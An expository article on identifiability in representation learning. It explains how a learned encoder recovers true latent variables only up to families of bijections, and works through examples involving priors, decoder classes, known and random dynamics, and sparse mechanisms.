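# Identifiability up to a family of bijections: when a learned encoder recovers the true latent variables only up to symmetries

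## Recovering latent variables up to a family of bijections

A latent variable model is a statistical model in which hidden quantities z, called latent variables, generate the observed data. For example, the position and size of an object may be the latent variables behind the pixel values in a photograph of it. The decoder g maps the latents to an observation x, and its inverse, the encoder g⁻¹, maps the observation back to the latents that generated it. In practice g is unknown, so a learning algorithm uses the observations alone to search a class of candidate decoders for one that reproduces them. The result is a learned decoder g̃ and its inverse, the learned encoder g̃⁻¹.

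Identifiability theory studies whether the observations are enough to determine the true decoder. Often they are not. Suppose that z is a temperature in degrees Celsius, but the learned encoder outputs Fahrenheit and the learned decoder expects Fahrenheit. The two discrepancies cancel, so every reconstruction is correct, and more data will not reveal the difference unless the scale of z was fixed beforehand. This case is fairly harmless, since one formula converts the learned latent into the true one. In other models the conversion is a rotation that mixes all the latents, or a scrambling with no simple description. Researchers therefore ask which maps of the latent space can relate the learned encoder to the true one.

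### What it means for the decoder to be a bijection

Most results in this field assume that the decoder g is injective, meaning that two different latent values never produce the same observation. Ahuja, Hartford and Bengio (2021), in *Properties from Mechanisms*, turn such a decoder into a bijection (a one-to-one pairing of the elements of two sets) by defining its inverse only on the data manifold 𝒳, the set of observations that g can produce. An image of random static, for example, then has no latent code. Their candidate decoders are all the bijections from the latent space onto 𝒳. This amounts to assuming that every candidate autoencoder, a pair of encoder and decoder that has to reproduce its input, does so perfectly. They concede that this assumption is strong, but it isolates the ambiguity that remains even when reconstruction is perfect.

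The assumption that different latent values produce different distributions rules out several situations that come up in practice. One is the collapsed latent, a hidden variable that has no influence on the data. It is a common problem in variational autoencoders, which combine a neural decoder with a prior (a probability distribution for the latents) and an approximate encoder. Wang, Blei and Cunningham, in *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability*, proved that an observation carries no information about its latent exactly when the likelihood of the data does not depend on that latent. Their example has 5,000 points from two well-separated clusters, and a model with a two-valued latent for cluster membership and a very flexible decoder. One best-fitting solution assigns each latent value its own cluster. Another fits equally well but assigns both latent values the same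 distribution, which covers both clusters, so a point carries no information about its latent value. The assumption excludes this second solution.

The assumption also fails when a model has more latents than the data can determine. If x = z₁ + z₂, the latents (1, 2) and (2, 1) both give x = 3, so no encoder can recover them from x. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) describes a solution for linear decoders. If at most s latents are non-zero at a time and any 2s columns of the decoder matrix are linearly independent, the decoder is injective on the latents that can occur.

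Coarse observations cause the same problem, because a continuous latent variable cannot map one-to-one onto a binary observation. In *Indeterminacy in Generative Models*, Xi and Bloem-Reddy (2023) consider it highly unlikely that their theory could cover discrete data with continuous latents, except under very strict restrictions.

### Observational equivalence and the indeterminacy map

Two decoders are observationally equivalent if even unlimited data could not distinguish them. Depending on the case, the data may be single observations, pairs of observations from successive moments, or observations with labels. Ahuja and colleagues write G_id for the set of all decoders in the model class that are observationally equivalent to the true decoder g. If G_id contains only g, the problem is exactly identified, which Xi and Bloem-Reddy call strong identifiability.

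Take any learned decoder g̃ in G_id and follow a latent value z through the true decoder and back through the learned encoder. The result is z̃ = g̃⁻¹(g(z)). The composite

a = g̃⁻¹∘g

is the indeterminacy map. It is a bijection of the latent space, and it turns each true latent into the learned one. Rearranging gives g̃⁻¹ = a∘g⁻¹ and g̃ = g∘a⁻¹, so the learned encoder is the true encoder followed by a, and the learned decoder undoes a before it does anything else. In the temperature example, a(z) = 1.8z + 32.

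In their Definition 1, Ahuja and colleagues let A be a family of bijections of the latent space. The learned encoder g̃⁻¹ recovers the true encoder g⁻¹ up to A if g̃⁻¹ = a∘g⁻¹ for some a in A. A model is identifiable up to A if every observationally equivalent encoder has this form. A bijection a satisfying this equation always exists, because any two bijections onto the same data manifold differ by a bijection of the latent space, so the definition restricts the learned encoder only when A is small.

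An ordinary autoencoder is the worst case. It only has to return its input after encoding and decoding it, and if a decoder g and encoder g⁻¹ do this, so do g∘a⁻¹ and a∘g⁻¹ for every bijection a. Perfect reconstruction alone therefore doesn't determine which latents the encoder has found. Ahuja and colleagues derive this as the trivial case of a theorem about data that evolve by a known rule, and they show that a non-trivial rule narrows the family of bijections.

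Throughout, when the latents are continuous, two maps count as equal if they differ only on a set of probability zero. The definitions concern the decoder as a function, not the weights of the network that computes it. Two networks with quite different weights can compute the same g, so identifying the function does not in general identify the weights, as Xi and Bloem-Reddy point out.

### The usual families

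For latents that are vectors of real numbers, nearly all published results recover the latents up to one of a few families of bijections. The table lists these families roughly from smallest to largest.

| Family A | An example with two latents: (z₁, z₂) becomes | Next larger families in the list |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | (z₁, z₂) | shifts, signed permutations |
| Shifts | (z₁ + 3, z₂ − 1) | affine, componentwise |
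| Signed permutations | (−z₂, z₁) | permutation with scaling, orthogonal |
| Permutation with scaling | (5z₂, −2z₁) | affine, componentwise |
| Orthogonal (rotations and reflections) | (z₁, z₂) turned by 45° | affine |
| Affine (invertible linear map plus shift) | (z₁ + z₂ + 3, z₂) | all bijections |
| Componentwise | (z₂³, z₁³ + z₁) | all bijections |
| All bijections | (z₁, z₂ + z₁²) | none |

Inclusion orders these families only partially. Signed permutations are exactly the maps that are both orthogonal and a permutation with scaling, but neither of those two larger families contains the other, because stretching an axis changes lengths and a 45° rotation mixes coordinates. Affine and componentwise maps are not nested either, since a 45° rotation is affine but not componentwise, and cubing each coordinate is componentwise but not affine. The maps that belong to both families are permutations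 with scaling, plus a shift. With more than one latent, therefore, neither "identifiable up to affine maps" nor "identifiable up to componentwise maps" is the stronger guarantee. With a single latent, every bijection of the line is componentwise, so "identifiable up to affine maps" is stronger.

Papers differ on how small A should be. *Towards efficient representation identification in supervised learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) calls recovery up to permutation the gold standard, because many later uses of the latents do not depend on their order. Xi and Bloem-Reddy set a stricter standard and look for models in which each observation has exactly one latent code. Whether such models are achievable depends a good deal on what is fixed in advance, as a small example shows.

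### Three states and three colours

Suppose a latent variable has three states, 1, 2 and 3, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a decoder maps each state to a different colour. The true decoder maps 1 to red, 2 to green and 3 to blue. An observer who sees a long sequence of colours learns that red occurs with frequency 0.5, green with 0.3 and blue with 0.2. The order of the colours adds no information, because the draws are independent.

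Three states can be paired one-to-one with three colours in six ways, and each pairing can reproduce the observed frequencies given a suitable prior.

| Learned decoder (colours of states 1, 2, 3) | Prior it needs | Indeterminacy map a |
|---|---|---|
| red, green, blue | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | identity |
| green, red, blue | (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) | swaps 1 and 2 |
| red, blue, green | (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) | swaps 2 and 3 |
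| green, blue, red | (0.3, 0.2, 0.5) | 1 → 3 → 2 → 1 |
| blue, red, green | (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) | 1 → 2 → 3 → 1 |
| blue, green, red | (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) | swaps 1 and 3 |

If the modeller fixes the prior at (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) before fitting, only the first row remains possible and the decoder is exactly identified. All six rows remain possible when the algorithm learns the prior without restriction, so the latent is then identifiable only up to relabelling.

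If the true prior is instead (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), green and blue are equally common. When the modeller fixes that prior, two decoders still fit the data, the true one and one that swaps green and blue. Frequency counts cannot distinguish them because swapping states 2 and 3 is an automorphism of the prior, meaning a bijection that leaves the distribution unchanged. The ambiguity is larger with a standard Gaussian prior, because every rotation is an automorphism.

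### The intersection theorem

Both the choice of prior and the choice of decoder class restrict the ambiguity, and Xi and Bloem-Reddy proved a theorem that says exactly how the two restrictions combine. Let F be the class of decoders and 𝒫 the class of priors that a model allows. Every decoder in F has to be injective, and all of them must have the same data manifold. Define two sets of bijections of the latent space:

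- A(F) contains every map of the form g̃⁻¹∘g, with g and g̃ both in F.
- A(𝒫) contains every map that carries some prior in 𝒫 to some prior in 𝒫, possibly the same one.

The theorem states that the model's indeterminacy maps are exactly the maps in A(F) ∩ A(𝒫). The model is strongly identifiable if and only if this intersection contains only the identity.

The proof uses the fact that a decoder g with prior P and a decoder g̃ with prior P̃ produce the same distribution of observations if and only if a = g̃⁻¹∘g carries P to P̃. If g applied to P and g̃ applied to P̃ give the same distribution on 𝒳, then applying g̃⁻¹ to both shows that a applied to P equals P̃. Conversely, if a carries P to P̃, then applying g̃ to P̃ gives the same distribution on 𝒳 as applying g̃∘a = g to P.

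To prove the theorem, first take an indeterminacy map. It has the form g̃⁻¹∘g by definition, so it is in A(F). By the preliminary fact, it carries one allowed prior to another, so it is also in A(𝒫). Conversely, take a map a in both sets. Because a is in A(F), there are decoders g and g̃ with a = g̃⁻¹∘g. Because a is in A(𝒫), there are priors P and P̃ such that a carries P to P̃. By the preliminary fact, the settings (g, P) and (g̃, P̃) are observationally equivalent, so a is an indeterminacy map. This direction requires that any allowed decoder can be paired with any allowed prior. If the choice of decoder limited the choice of prior, the intersection could contain maps that are not indeterminacy maps.

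In the colour example, F contains all six decoders, so A(F) contains all six permutations and the intersection depends only on which priors are allowed. The prior (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) has only the identity as an automorphism, and the prior (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) has the identity and one swap. When every prior is allowed, each permutation carries some prior to another. The intersection therefore contains one, two and six permutations in the three cases, as before.

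Restricting the decoders can remove the remaining ambiguity. Suppose the three colours sit on a wheel and F contains only the three decoders obtained by turning it (red-green-blue, green-blue-red and blue-red-green). Then A(F) consists of the identity and the two cyclic maps. This restriction alone leaves three decoders, and the fixed prior (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) alone leaves two. Together they leave only one, because the swap of 2 and 3 is not a turn of the wheel.

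The theorem also explains a difference between fixed and learned priors. With a single fixed prior, A(𝒫) contains only that prior's automorphisms. If the algorithm can learn the prior, A(𝒫) also includes every map from one allowed prior to another. Xi and Bloem-Reddy conclude that strong identifiability seems much easier to get with a fixed prior, and they use one to construct nonlinear models with a single decoder.

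They acknowledge that the theorem is descriptive rather than constructive. It reduces an identifiability question to calculating two sets, which is the hard part for most model classes.

### Decoders with noise

In many models, the latent determines only a distribution from which the observation is drawn. Xi and Bloem-Reddy allow noise of one fixed form, provided that two noisy distributions agree only if the corresponding noiseless distributions agree. Squires and Ravikumar extend the theorem to decoders whose noise may depend on the latent.

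Their two-state example shows why identifiability requires some condition. In the first model, state a occurs with probability 3/4 and state b with probability 1/4. State a yields the observation u with probability 2/3 and v otherwise, and state b always yields v. In the second model, states c and d are equally likely, c always yields u, and d always yields v. Both models produce u and v half the time each. But every observation in the second model determines the state, while a and b are equally likely given v in the first. No relabelling of states turns one model into the other, so the states are not identified even up to a bijection.

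Their condition is called Blackwell reducibility, after the statistician David Blackwell. Every decoder in the class must factor into an injective map into some intermediate space, which may differ between decoders, followed by a noise stage that all the decoders share. The shared stage must map different distributions on the intermediate space to different distributions of observations. The two models above fail this condition because a shared stage would need a point that yields u with probability 2/3, and the observations from that point would have the same distribution as those from a two-to-one mixture of the points that yield u and v for certain.

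Additive Gaussian noise of fixed covariance satisfies this condition, and so do mixtures of Gaussians with distinct means, where the latent is the component index. For the mixtures, the first stage maps component k to its mean and covariance, and the shared stage draws from the Gaussian with those parameters. Yakowitz and Spragins (1968) proved that this shared stage maps different distributions to different distributions.

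Squires and Ravikumar prove a version of the intersection theorem for models that satisfy Blackwell reducibility with a continuous first stage. They also assume that the priors all assign probability zero to the same events and leave no region of the latent space empty. Under these assumptions, the model is identifiable up to a group G of bijections if G contains every latent map that both the class of priors and the class of noisy decoders allow. *Concept Modulation Models* (Yi, Lu and colleagues, 2026) further extends the criterion to data from several known conditions, where a single map has to fit all the conditions.

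### Why the family should be a group

That statement requires A to be a group, which means that A contains the identity, the inverse of each of its members, and the composite of any two of them. These three properties make "the same up to A" an equivalence relation. Because A contains the identity, every encoder is the same as itself. Because A contains inverses, if one encoder is the same as a second, the second is the same as the first. Because A contains composites, if the first is the same as the second and the second is the same as a third, the first is the same as the third. The relation therefore sorts encoders into separate classes. All eight families in the table above are groups.

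The sets in the intersection theorem always have the first two properties. They may lack the third. Go back to the three colours, keep all six decoders, and allow exactly three priors: (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.2, 0.3). No prior among them has two equal entries, so for each ordered pair of priors exactly one permutation carries the first to the second:

- from each prior to itself, the identity;
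- between the first and the second, the swap of states 1 and 2, in both directions;
- between the first and the third, the swap of states 2 and 3, in both directions;
- from the second to the third, the cycle 1 → 3 → 2 → 1, and from the third to the second, its inverse.

That makes five of the six permutations. The missing one, the swap of 1 and 3, is a composite of two that do occur: the cycle 1 → 3 → 2 → 1, followed by the swap of 1 and 2. These two cannot be applied in sequence, because the cycle ends at the third prior, and swapping states 1 and 2 there gives (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), which the model does not allow. So one encoder may be the same as a second up to these five maps, and the second the same as a third, while the first and third are not the same.

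Observational equivalence relates complete settings, each a decoder together with its prior, and is always an equivalence relation. The defect comes from pooling maps that start from different priors. For any true prior among the three, only three indeterminacy maps are available, and G_id contains three decoders. Xi and Bloem-Reddy define such local sets of maps and prove that the maps starting from one setting generate exactly the settings equivalent to it.

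There are two ways to restore a group. The first is to fix a single prior. The automorphisms of one distribution always form a group, so the indeterminacy maps do too if the decoder class places no further limit on them, as here. The second is to report a somewhat larger group that contains all the maps, as Squires and Ravikumar do. In the example, the smallest such group contains all six permutations, so "identifiable up to relabelling" is correct but overstates the ambiguity.

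### Agreement between models and agreement with the truth

So far the comparison has been between a learned encoder and the true one. In practice the true encoder is rarely available, but people can compare two separately trained models. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, define a kind of identifiability for each comparison. A model is statistically identifiable up to a group H if the encoders of any two optimal solutions agree after applying some map in H. It is structurally identifiable up to H if every optimal encoder agrees with the true latents after applying some map in H.

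They trace the two ideas to separate traditions. Statistics textbooks call a parameter identifiable if different values of it always give different distributions of the data, a definition that doesn't refer to a true model. Econometricians, following Koopmans and Reiersøl in 1950, assumed that some structure in the model generated the observed distribution and asked whether any other structure in the model could have generated it too.

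Structural identifiability implies statistical identifiability, since two encoders that both match the truth up to H must match each other up to H. The converse is false. In one counterexample from Nelson and colleagues, a straight line is fitted to data that come from a curve, and everyone with enough data gets the same wrong line. The colours give another counterexample. Let the true prior be (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), as at the start, and suppose the modeller wrongly fixes it at (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). Only the decoder in the last row of the six-decoder table then fits the data, so every run of the algorithm finds it and fits perfectly. But that decoder assigns state 3 to red, when the true state is 1. Because the fit is perfect and all the runs agree, the error cannot be detected from the data, and confidence in the recovered states has to rest on the reasons for choosing that prior.

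Real encoders never agree perfectly, even after the best choice of map, so Nelson and colleagues add a tolerance. A model is statistically ε-near-identifiable up to H if for any two optimal encoders f and f′ there is a map h in H such that f(x) and h(f′(x)) are at most ε apart, for all observations x except a set of probability zero. The structural version replaces f(x) with the true latent u(x), so h(f′(x)) must be within ε of u(x). When ε = 0, the structural version is the same as the definition of Ahuja and colleagues.

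If every encoder lies within a tolerance ε of the truth up to H, then any two encoders lie within 2Cε of each other up to H, where C bounds how far the maps in H can stretch distances. C is 1 for rotations, but there is no such bound for invertible linear maps. Being within ε up to H is not an equivalence relation, even when H is a group, because errors accumulate from one comparison to the next. Since ε is a distance in the latent space, it means little unless compared with the spread of the codes. Nelson and colleagues divide by the diameter of the latent space when they measure agreement between trained models.

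All of these notions assume unlimited data and perfect fitting. Ahuja and colleagues define a problem as identified if it has a unique solution with infinite data and no limit on the capacity of the model. Xi and Bloem-Reddy call identifiability an asymptotic property that no finite data set can achieve. Nelson and colleagues leave finite samples and imperfect optimisation to later work. Their ε doesn't account for either, because it measures the distance between exact minimisers of the expected loss, which are never available in practice.

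If the prior in the colour example is fixed at (0.5, 0.26, 0.24) and is correct, the theorem leaves a single decoder because the three entries differ. With 100 observations, however, the rarer of the last two colours appears more often than the more common one in over a third of samples, and the best-fitting decoder is then wrong. With 10,000 observations, this happens in fewer than one in 400 samples.

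## Known dynamics

In the three-colour example, the order of the observations carried no information because successive states were independent. But many hidden quantities depend on their own past. A ball's position and velocity in one video frame largely determine where it will be in the next, so someone who knows the rule of motion can discard every decoder whose latents break it.

Ahuja and colleagues worked out which decoders remain. Their running example is a video of bouncing balls. The latent z_t contains the balls' positions, velocities and accelerations at time t, and a rendering engine g turns it into the image x_t = g(z_t). A mechanism m maps the latent space to itself and gives the state in the next frame, z_{t+1} = m(z_t). Newton's first law describes m between collisions, and his third law describes it when two balls collide. They first assume that the learner knows m and sees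 only the images. The latents don't have to be independent, which is useful here because balls of different mass that start with equal momentum have different speeds, so mass and velocity are correlated.

### The observation identity

Since z_t = g⁻¹(x_t), consecutive images satisfy

x_{t+1} = g(m(g⁻¹(x_t))).

In words, encode the image, advance the state by one step, and decode. A candidate decoder g̃ has to pass the same test with its own encoder. If the data include every image in 𝒳 together with its successor, the candidates that pass are those with

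g∘m∘g⁻¹ = g̃∘m∘g̃⁻¹,

and they make up G_id.

A bijection a of the latent space is an equivariance of m if a∘m = m∘a, meaning that applying a before or after a step of the dynamics gives the same result. Ahuja and colleagues proved that G_id consists of exactly the decoders g∘a⁻¹ in which a is an equivariance of m.

For one direction, take any g̃ in G_id, with indeterminacy map a = g̃⁻¹∘g. Apply both sides of the equation above to the image x = g(z), and then apply g̃⁻¹ to the results. The left side becomes g̃⁻¹(g(m(z))), which is a(m(z)). The right side becomes m(g̃⁻¹(g(z))), which is m(a(z)). So a commutes with m. For the other direction, take an equivariance a and set g̃ = g∘a⁻¹. Then

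g̃∘m∘g̃⁻¹ = g∘a⁻¹∘m∘a∘g⁻¹ = g∘a⁻¹∘a∘m∘g⁻¹ = g∘m∘g⁻¹,

so g̃ passes the test.

The equivariances of m, meaning the bijections that commute with it, always form a group, because their inverses and composites also commute with m. The size of the group depends on m. It is largest when m is the identity, as in an ordinary autoencoder, because the identity commutes with every bijection.

Suppose instead that the three states of the colour example follow the cycle 1 → 2 → 3 → 1. Of the six permutations, only the identity and the two cyclic maps commute with this rule, so three decoders remain, differing only in where on the cycle they place the system. For any invertible rule m, an encoder that always outputs the next state, m(z), fits the data as well as the true one, because m commutes with itself. A single invertible rule therefore never identifies the decoder exactly unless something else restricts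 the decoders. A non-invertible rule can identify it exactly, for example when state 1 leads to 2, 2 leads to 3, and 3 stays at 3, because only the identity commutes with that rule.

In the bouncing-ball video, one surviving map is a change of units. A rule for free motion commutes with a switch from metres to inches, so the sequence does not determine which unit the encoder uses. The unit is fixed if m contains a known constant with units, such as the strength of gravity in metres per second squared. The learned code for a property that never changes, such as the ball's colour, can be any relabelling, because m acts on that property as the identity. In free motion, the code for position can also use a different unit for each colour.

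### One rule and two rules on a line

Let the latent be a single real number and let m(z) = 2z. An equivariance has to satisfy a(2z) = 2a(z). Putting z = 0 gives a(0) = 0. Everywhere else the ratio a(z)/z takes the same value at z and at 2z, so it repeats whenever log₂|z| grows by 1. The surviving maps therefore include

a(z) = z·p(log₂|z|)

for any positive function p with period 1 that keeps a continuous and increasing. One choice is p(u) = 2^(0.1·sin(2πu)). This map leaves 1, √2 and 2 where they are, but moves 1.19 to 1.27 and 1.68 to 1.57. The same distortion reappears at twice the size between 2 and 4, and again between 4 and 8. An encoder that outputs these distorted values predicts every next observation correctly.

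Requiring a to be differentiable at 0 removes all such maps. The ratio a(z)/z is the same at z, z/2, z/4 and so on, and along this sequence it tends to c, the derivative of a at 0. The ratio therefore equals c for every nonzero z, and a(z) = cz. The wavy map is not differentiable at 0 because its ratio keeps oscillating between 0.93 and 1.07 as z approaches 0. The map a is differentiable if every decoder in the class is differentiable and has a differentiable inverse, so the result combines a restriction on the decoders with the known rule.

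If there is a second known rule, 2z + 1, and the learner knows which rule applies at each step, only one decoder remains. A map a(z) = cz commutes with the new rule only if c(2z + 1) = 2cz + 1, which requires c = 1. The rule 2z alone allows stretches around 0 and 2z + 1 alone allows stretches around −1, and the identity is the only map that both rules allow.

With both rules, continuity is enough to make a the identity. The rules give a(2z + 1) = 2a(z) + 1 = a(2z) + 1, so adding 1 to the input of a adds 1 to its output. Since a(0) = 0, every integer stays fixed. Because a(2z) = 2a(z), every multiple of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on also stays fixed. These numbers lie arbitrarily close to every real number, so a continuous a fixes every real number.

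When several mechanisms are known, the encoder recovers the latents up to the equivariances that all the mechanisms share. Ahuja and colleagues describe this as a blessing of complex environments, since diverse mechanisms tend to share few equivariances. An experimenter could use this in the video by changing the gravity or the masses of the balls.

### Affine rules in several dimensions

Many physical systems are approximately affine over a short time step, m_t(z) = Mz + b_t, where M is a fixed matrix and b_t is a known push that changes from step to step. For d latent variables and a nonlinear decoder, Ahuja and colleagues proved that the encoder is identified up to a shift z → z + p if the following hold:

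- M is known and invertible, with d linearly independent eigenvectors and d distinct eigenvalues.
- The pushes take at least d + 1 known values b¹, …, b^{d+1}, and the differences b² − b¹, …, b^{d+1} − b¹ are linearly independent.
- Written in the basis of eigenvectors of M, the difference between some two of the pushes has no zero component.
- The map a is analytic (near every point it equals its Taylor series) and meets a technical regularity condition on its second derivatives.

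The proof compares two pushes, b and b′. Since a commutes with both rules, a(Mz + b) = Ma(z) + b and a(Mz + b′) = Ma(z) + b′. Subtracting shows that moving the input of a by b − b′ moves the output by the same amount. Together with the regularity condition, this implies that a is affine, a(z) = Az + p. The matrix A leaves d independent differences unchanged, so it is the identity matrix and a(z) = z + p.

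Some analytic maps fail the regularity condition, contrary to a conjecture by Ahuja and colleagues that would have made the condition superfluous. For example, with one latent, M = 1 and pushes 0 and 1, a point either stays put or moves by exactly 1. The map a(z) = z + 0.1·sin(2πz) is analytic and commutes with both rules, but it isn't a shift. Whole-unit moves don't determine how the encoder spaces the points in between. This problem does not arise if no eigenvalue of M has absolute value 1. In that case, for a continuous a, the difference w(y) = a(y) − y is bounded, because it repeats in d independent directions, and it satisfies w(Mz + b) = Mw(z). Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, the largest size of w must then equal |λ| times itself, so it must be zero.

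Shifts, too, survive only in special cases. Substituting a(z) = z + p into the condition gives

a(Mz + b) = Mz + b + p and Ma(z) + b = Mz + Mp + b,

so a shift survives only if Mp = p. If 1 is not an eigenvalue of M, then p = 0 and the decoder is exactly identified. For an example where a shift does survive, let the latents be the position and velocity of a ball slowed by drag. In each step the position increases by the velocity, and the velocity falls to 0.9 of its value. Then Mp = p holds exactly when the velocity part of p is zero. The encoder recovers the velocity exactly and the position up to the choice of origin.

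Ahuja and colleagues show that if the decoder is known to be linear, x = Gz, a single affine rule Mz + b determines G exactly, provided that the eigenvalues of M are distinct and b has no zero component in the eigenvector basis of M.

### Unknown mechanisms and imitators

In practice the learner rarely knows the mechanism. It may have only a list of possible mechanisms, which Ahuja and colleagues call the hypothesis class. It must then find a decoder and choose a mechanism from the list for each time step so that together they reproduce the data. Ahuja and colleagues assume that at each step the learner sees what happens to every possible observation, so it knows which transitions share a mechanism but not which mechanism that is.

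This creates a second source of ambiguity. A mechanism m₂ imitates m₁ through a bijection a if a∘m₁ = m₂∘a. When the true state moves from z to m₁(z), the learned latent moves from a(z) to m₂(a(z)). This equals a(m₁(z)), the learned code of the new state, so the errors in the learned latents and the learned mechanism cancel.

Addition and multiplication are an example. If the true mechanism adds latents and the hypothesis class also contains one that multiplies them, the learner can encode each latent z as exp(z) and multiply, because exp(z₁ + z₂) = exp(z₁)·exp(z₂). True latents 2 and 3 with sum 5 become e² and e³ with product e⁵, which is the learned code of 5. (The learned latents are then always positive, so strictly the example needs a second latent space.)

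Ahuja and colleagues proved that equivariances and imitators are the only sources of ambiguity. The remaining ambiguity consists of the bijections a such that every mechanism m₁ in use has some m₂ in the hypothesis class with a∘m₁ = m₂∘a. Because the same a must work for all the mechanisms in use, it matters whether a mechanism is in use or merely in the hypothesis class, as the doubling rules on the line show.

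| Rules in use | Rules in the hypothesis class | Continuous maps that survive |
|---|---|---|
| 2z, 2z + 1 | 2z, 2z + 1 | z and −z − 1 |
| 2z, 2z + 1 | 2z, 2z + 1, 2z + 3 | z, −z − 1, 3z, −3z − 3, 2z − 1, −2z − 3 |
| 2z, 2z + 1, 2z + 3 | 2z, 2z + 1, 2z + 3 | z |
| 2z, 2z + 1 | 2z + b for every number b | all affine maps |

When the learner knew which of the two rules applied at each step, only the identity survived. Without that knowledge, the map −z − 1 also survives, because it exchanges 2z and 2z + 1. Applying it twice gives the identity. Ahuja and colleagues prove more generally that when the hypothesis class is finite and every mechanism in it is used, repeating any surviving map enough times gives an equivariance of any given mechanism.

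Adding an unused rule to the hypothesis class can never reduce ambiguity. For example, adding 2z + 3 when the system doesn't use it increases the number of decoders from two to six, because wrong decoders can use the extra rule to match the data. If the system does use 2z + 3, only one decoder is left. Any surviving map must then permute the pushes 0, 1 and 3, and their unequal gaps rule out every permutation except the identity.

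In the worst case, the hypothesis class is so flexible that it contains a∘m∘a⁻¹ for every bijection a. Each of these mechanisms imitates m, so the learner does no better than an ordinary autoencoder. A moderately rich class can still be informative. Ahuja and colleagues show that if the mechanism is assumed only to be affine, with M staying the same while the pushes change, the learner recovers the latents up to an affine map a(z) = Az + p. The learned matrix is then AMA⁻¹, which has the same eigenvalues as M. The learner therefore recovers the system's growth rates and frequencies even though it can't recover the individual latents.

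### Random dynamics

If the next state also depends on chance, the mechanism becomes m(z, U), where U is random noise, and a learned model has to match the distribution of the next observation given the current one. Ahuja and colleagues require the map a to be smooth with a smooth inverse. Such a map remains an ambiguity if, for every mechanism m in use, some m′ in the hypothesis class makes a(m(z, U)) and m′(a(z), U) equal in distribution, rather than exactly equal, for every z. The earlier proof still works because applying the same smooth bijection to two equal distributions keeps them equal.

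This result let them re-derive a theorem about videos. In *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding*, Klindt, Schott and colleagues (2020) had measured how the position and size of objects change between video frames, using more than 300,000 transitions. Most changes were tiny and a few were large, so they modelled the latents as a random walk, Z_{t+1} = Z_t + V, in which the coordinates of V are independent and have a generalised Laplace density, proportional to exp(−λ|v|^α). A Gaussian has α = 2, and smaller values of α give rarer but larger jumps. They proved that if α is below 2, λ and α are known, and the latent for the first frame has a standard Gaussian distribution, the latents are identified up to permutations and sign flips. They built a variational autoencoder on this model and called it SlowVAE.

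In the version of Ahuja and colleagues, a known mechanism means that a(z + V) and a(z) + V have the same distribution for every z. The derivation has four steps:

1. Let f be the density of V, and let J(w) be the matrix of partial derivatives of a at w. Equality of the two distributions means that f(a(w) − a(z))·|det J(w)| = f(w − z) for all w and z. Setting w = z gives |det J(w)| = 1.
2. Therefore f(a(w) − a(z)) = f(w − z). Since f(v) depends only on Σ|vᵢ|^α and decreases as that sum grows, a preserves this sum for the difference between any two points.
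3. If α is at least 1, the α-th root of the sum is a norm, and the Mazur–Ulam theorem states that a bijection preserving distances in a norm is affine. So a(z) = Az + q.
4. Then AV and V have the same distribution. Comparing covariances shows that A is orthogonal. The coordinates of AV are also independent and non-Gaussian, and by a theorem of Pierre Comon (1994) this is possible only if A is a permutation with scaling. An orthogonal matrix of that kind is a signed permutation.

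For α below 1, the α-th root of Σ|vᵢ|^α is not a norm, so the third step needs another argument. This case matters because Klindt and colleagues found that α ≈ 0.5 fitted their videos best, although SlowVAE uses α = 1 for convenience. Because a is smooth, it is approximately linear at small scales, so J(w) must itself preserve Σ|vᵢ|^α at every point. Only signed permutations do that, and since J(w) is continuous, it must be the same signed permutation everywhere.

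The derivation works for every α other than 2, including values above 2, which the original theorem did not cover. With α = 1 and λ = 1, a step of length 1 along the diagonal has only 0.66 times the density of a step of length 1 along an axis, so rotating the latents by 45° would produce the wrong proportion of diagonal steps. With Gaussian noise (α = 2), both steps have the same density, and no rotation can be ruled out. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, likewise find that the state and its transition rule are identified only up to a shared orthogonal map when the dynamics are linear and Gaussian.

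Ahuja and colleagues recover the latents up to permutations, sign flips and an offset q. They list the distribution of the first latent among the known quantities, but the steps above never use it, so q remains. Klindt and colleagues do use it. Any non-zero offset changes a standard Gaussian, even when combined with sign flips, so their theorem has no offset.

Knowing the exact noise distribution is a strong requirement. In a variant, Ahuja and colleagues assume only that the coordinates of V are independent and non-Gaussian with mean zero, and that the frames are so close together that the steps become vanishingly small. The latents are still identified up to the same family of bijections, although in their proof the learned steps have the same variance as the true ones, which fixes the scale.

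Real videos also violate the theorem's assumption that different quantities change independently. Klindt and colleagues found complex dependencies between these changes, since motion typically alters both an object's position and its apparent size. They also tested SlowVAE on data with uniformly distributed, categorical or periodic latents, which the theorem does not cover. It often outperformed earlier methods on established benchmarks, so the approach can work outside the theorem's conditions, but without a guarantee.

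### Sparse unknown dynamics

Independent noise alone doesn't identify the latents when the dynamics are unknown. *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample in which the next state is a symmetric matrix times the current one, plus independent Gaussian noise of equal variance. For instance, each of two latents might become 0.8 times itself plus 0.1 times the other, plus noise. The rescaled sum (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and difference (z₁ − z₂)/√2 then evolve separately, with factors 0.9 and 0.7, and their noise is independent with the same variance as before. A model with these latents fits the data as well as the true model and is simpler, because its latents don't influence each other.

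Lachapelle and colleagues show that simplicity can still be a reliable guide under stronger assumptions. They draw the dynamics as a graph, with an arrow from latent j to latent i if the past of j directly influences the present of i. Without knowing this graph, the learner searches for a model that fits the data perfectly and has no more arrows than the true graph. The sparsest graph that allows a perfect fit meets this requirement. They also assume that latents don't influence each other within a single time step, which is reasonable if the frames are close together but may fail if they are far apart.

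They also need a condition called sufficient influence. Roughly, the effect of past latents on present ones has to vary across states in as many independent ways as the graph has arrows. The linear Gaussian example violates this condition because the past has the same influence in every state.

Under these assumptions the learner recovers the graph up to relabelling, and the graph determines which latents can remain mixed. After relabelling, learned latent i can depend on true latent j only if

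- every latent that influences i also influences j, and
- every latent that i influences is also influenced by j.

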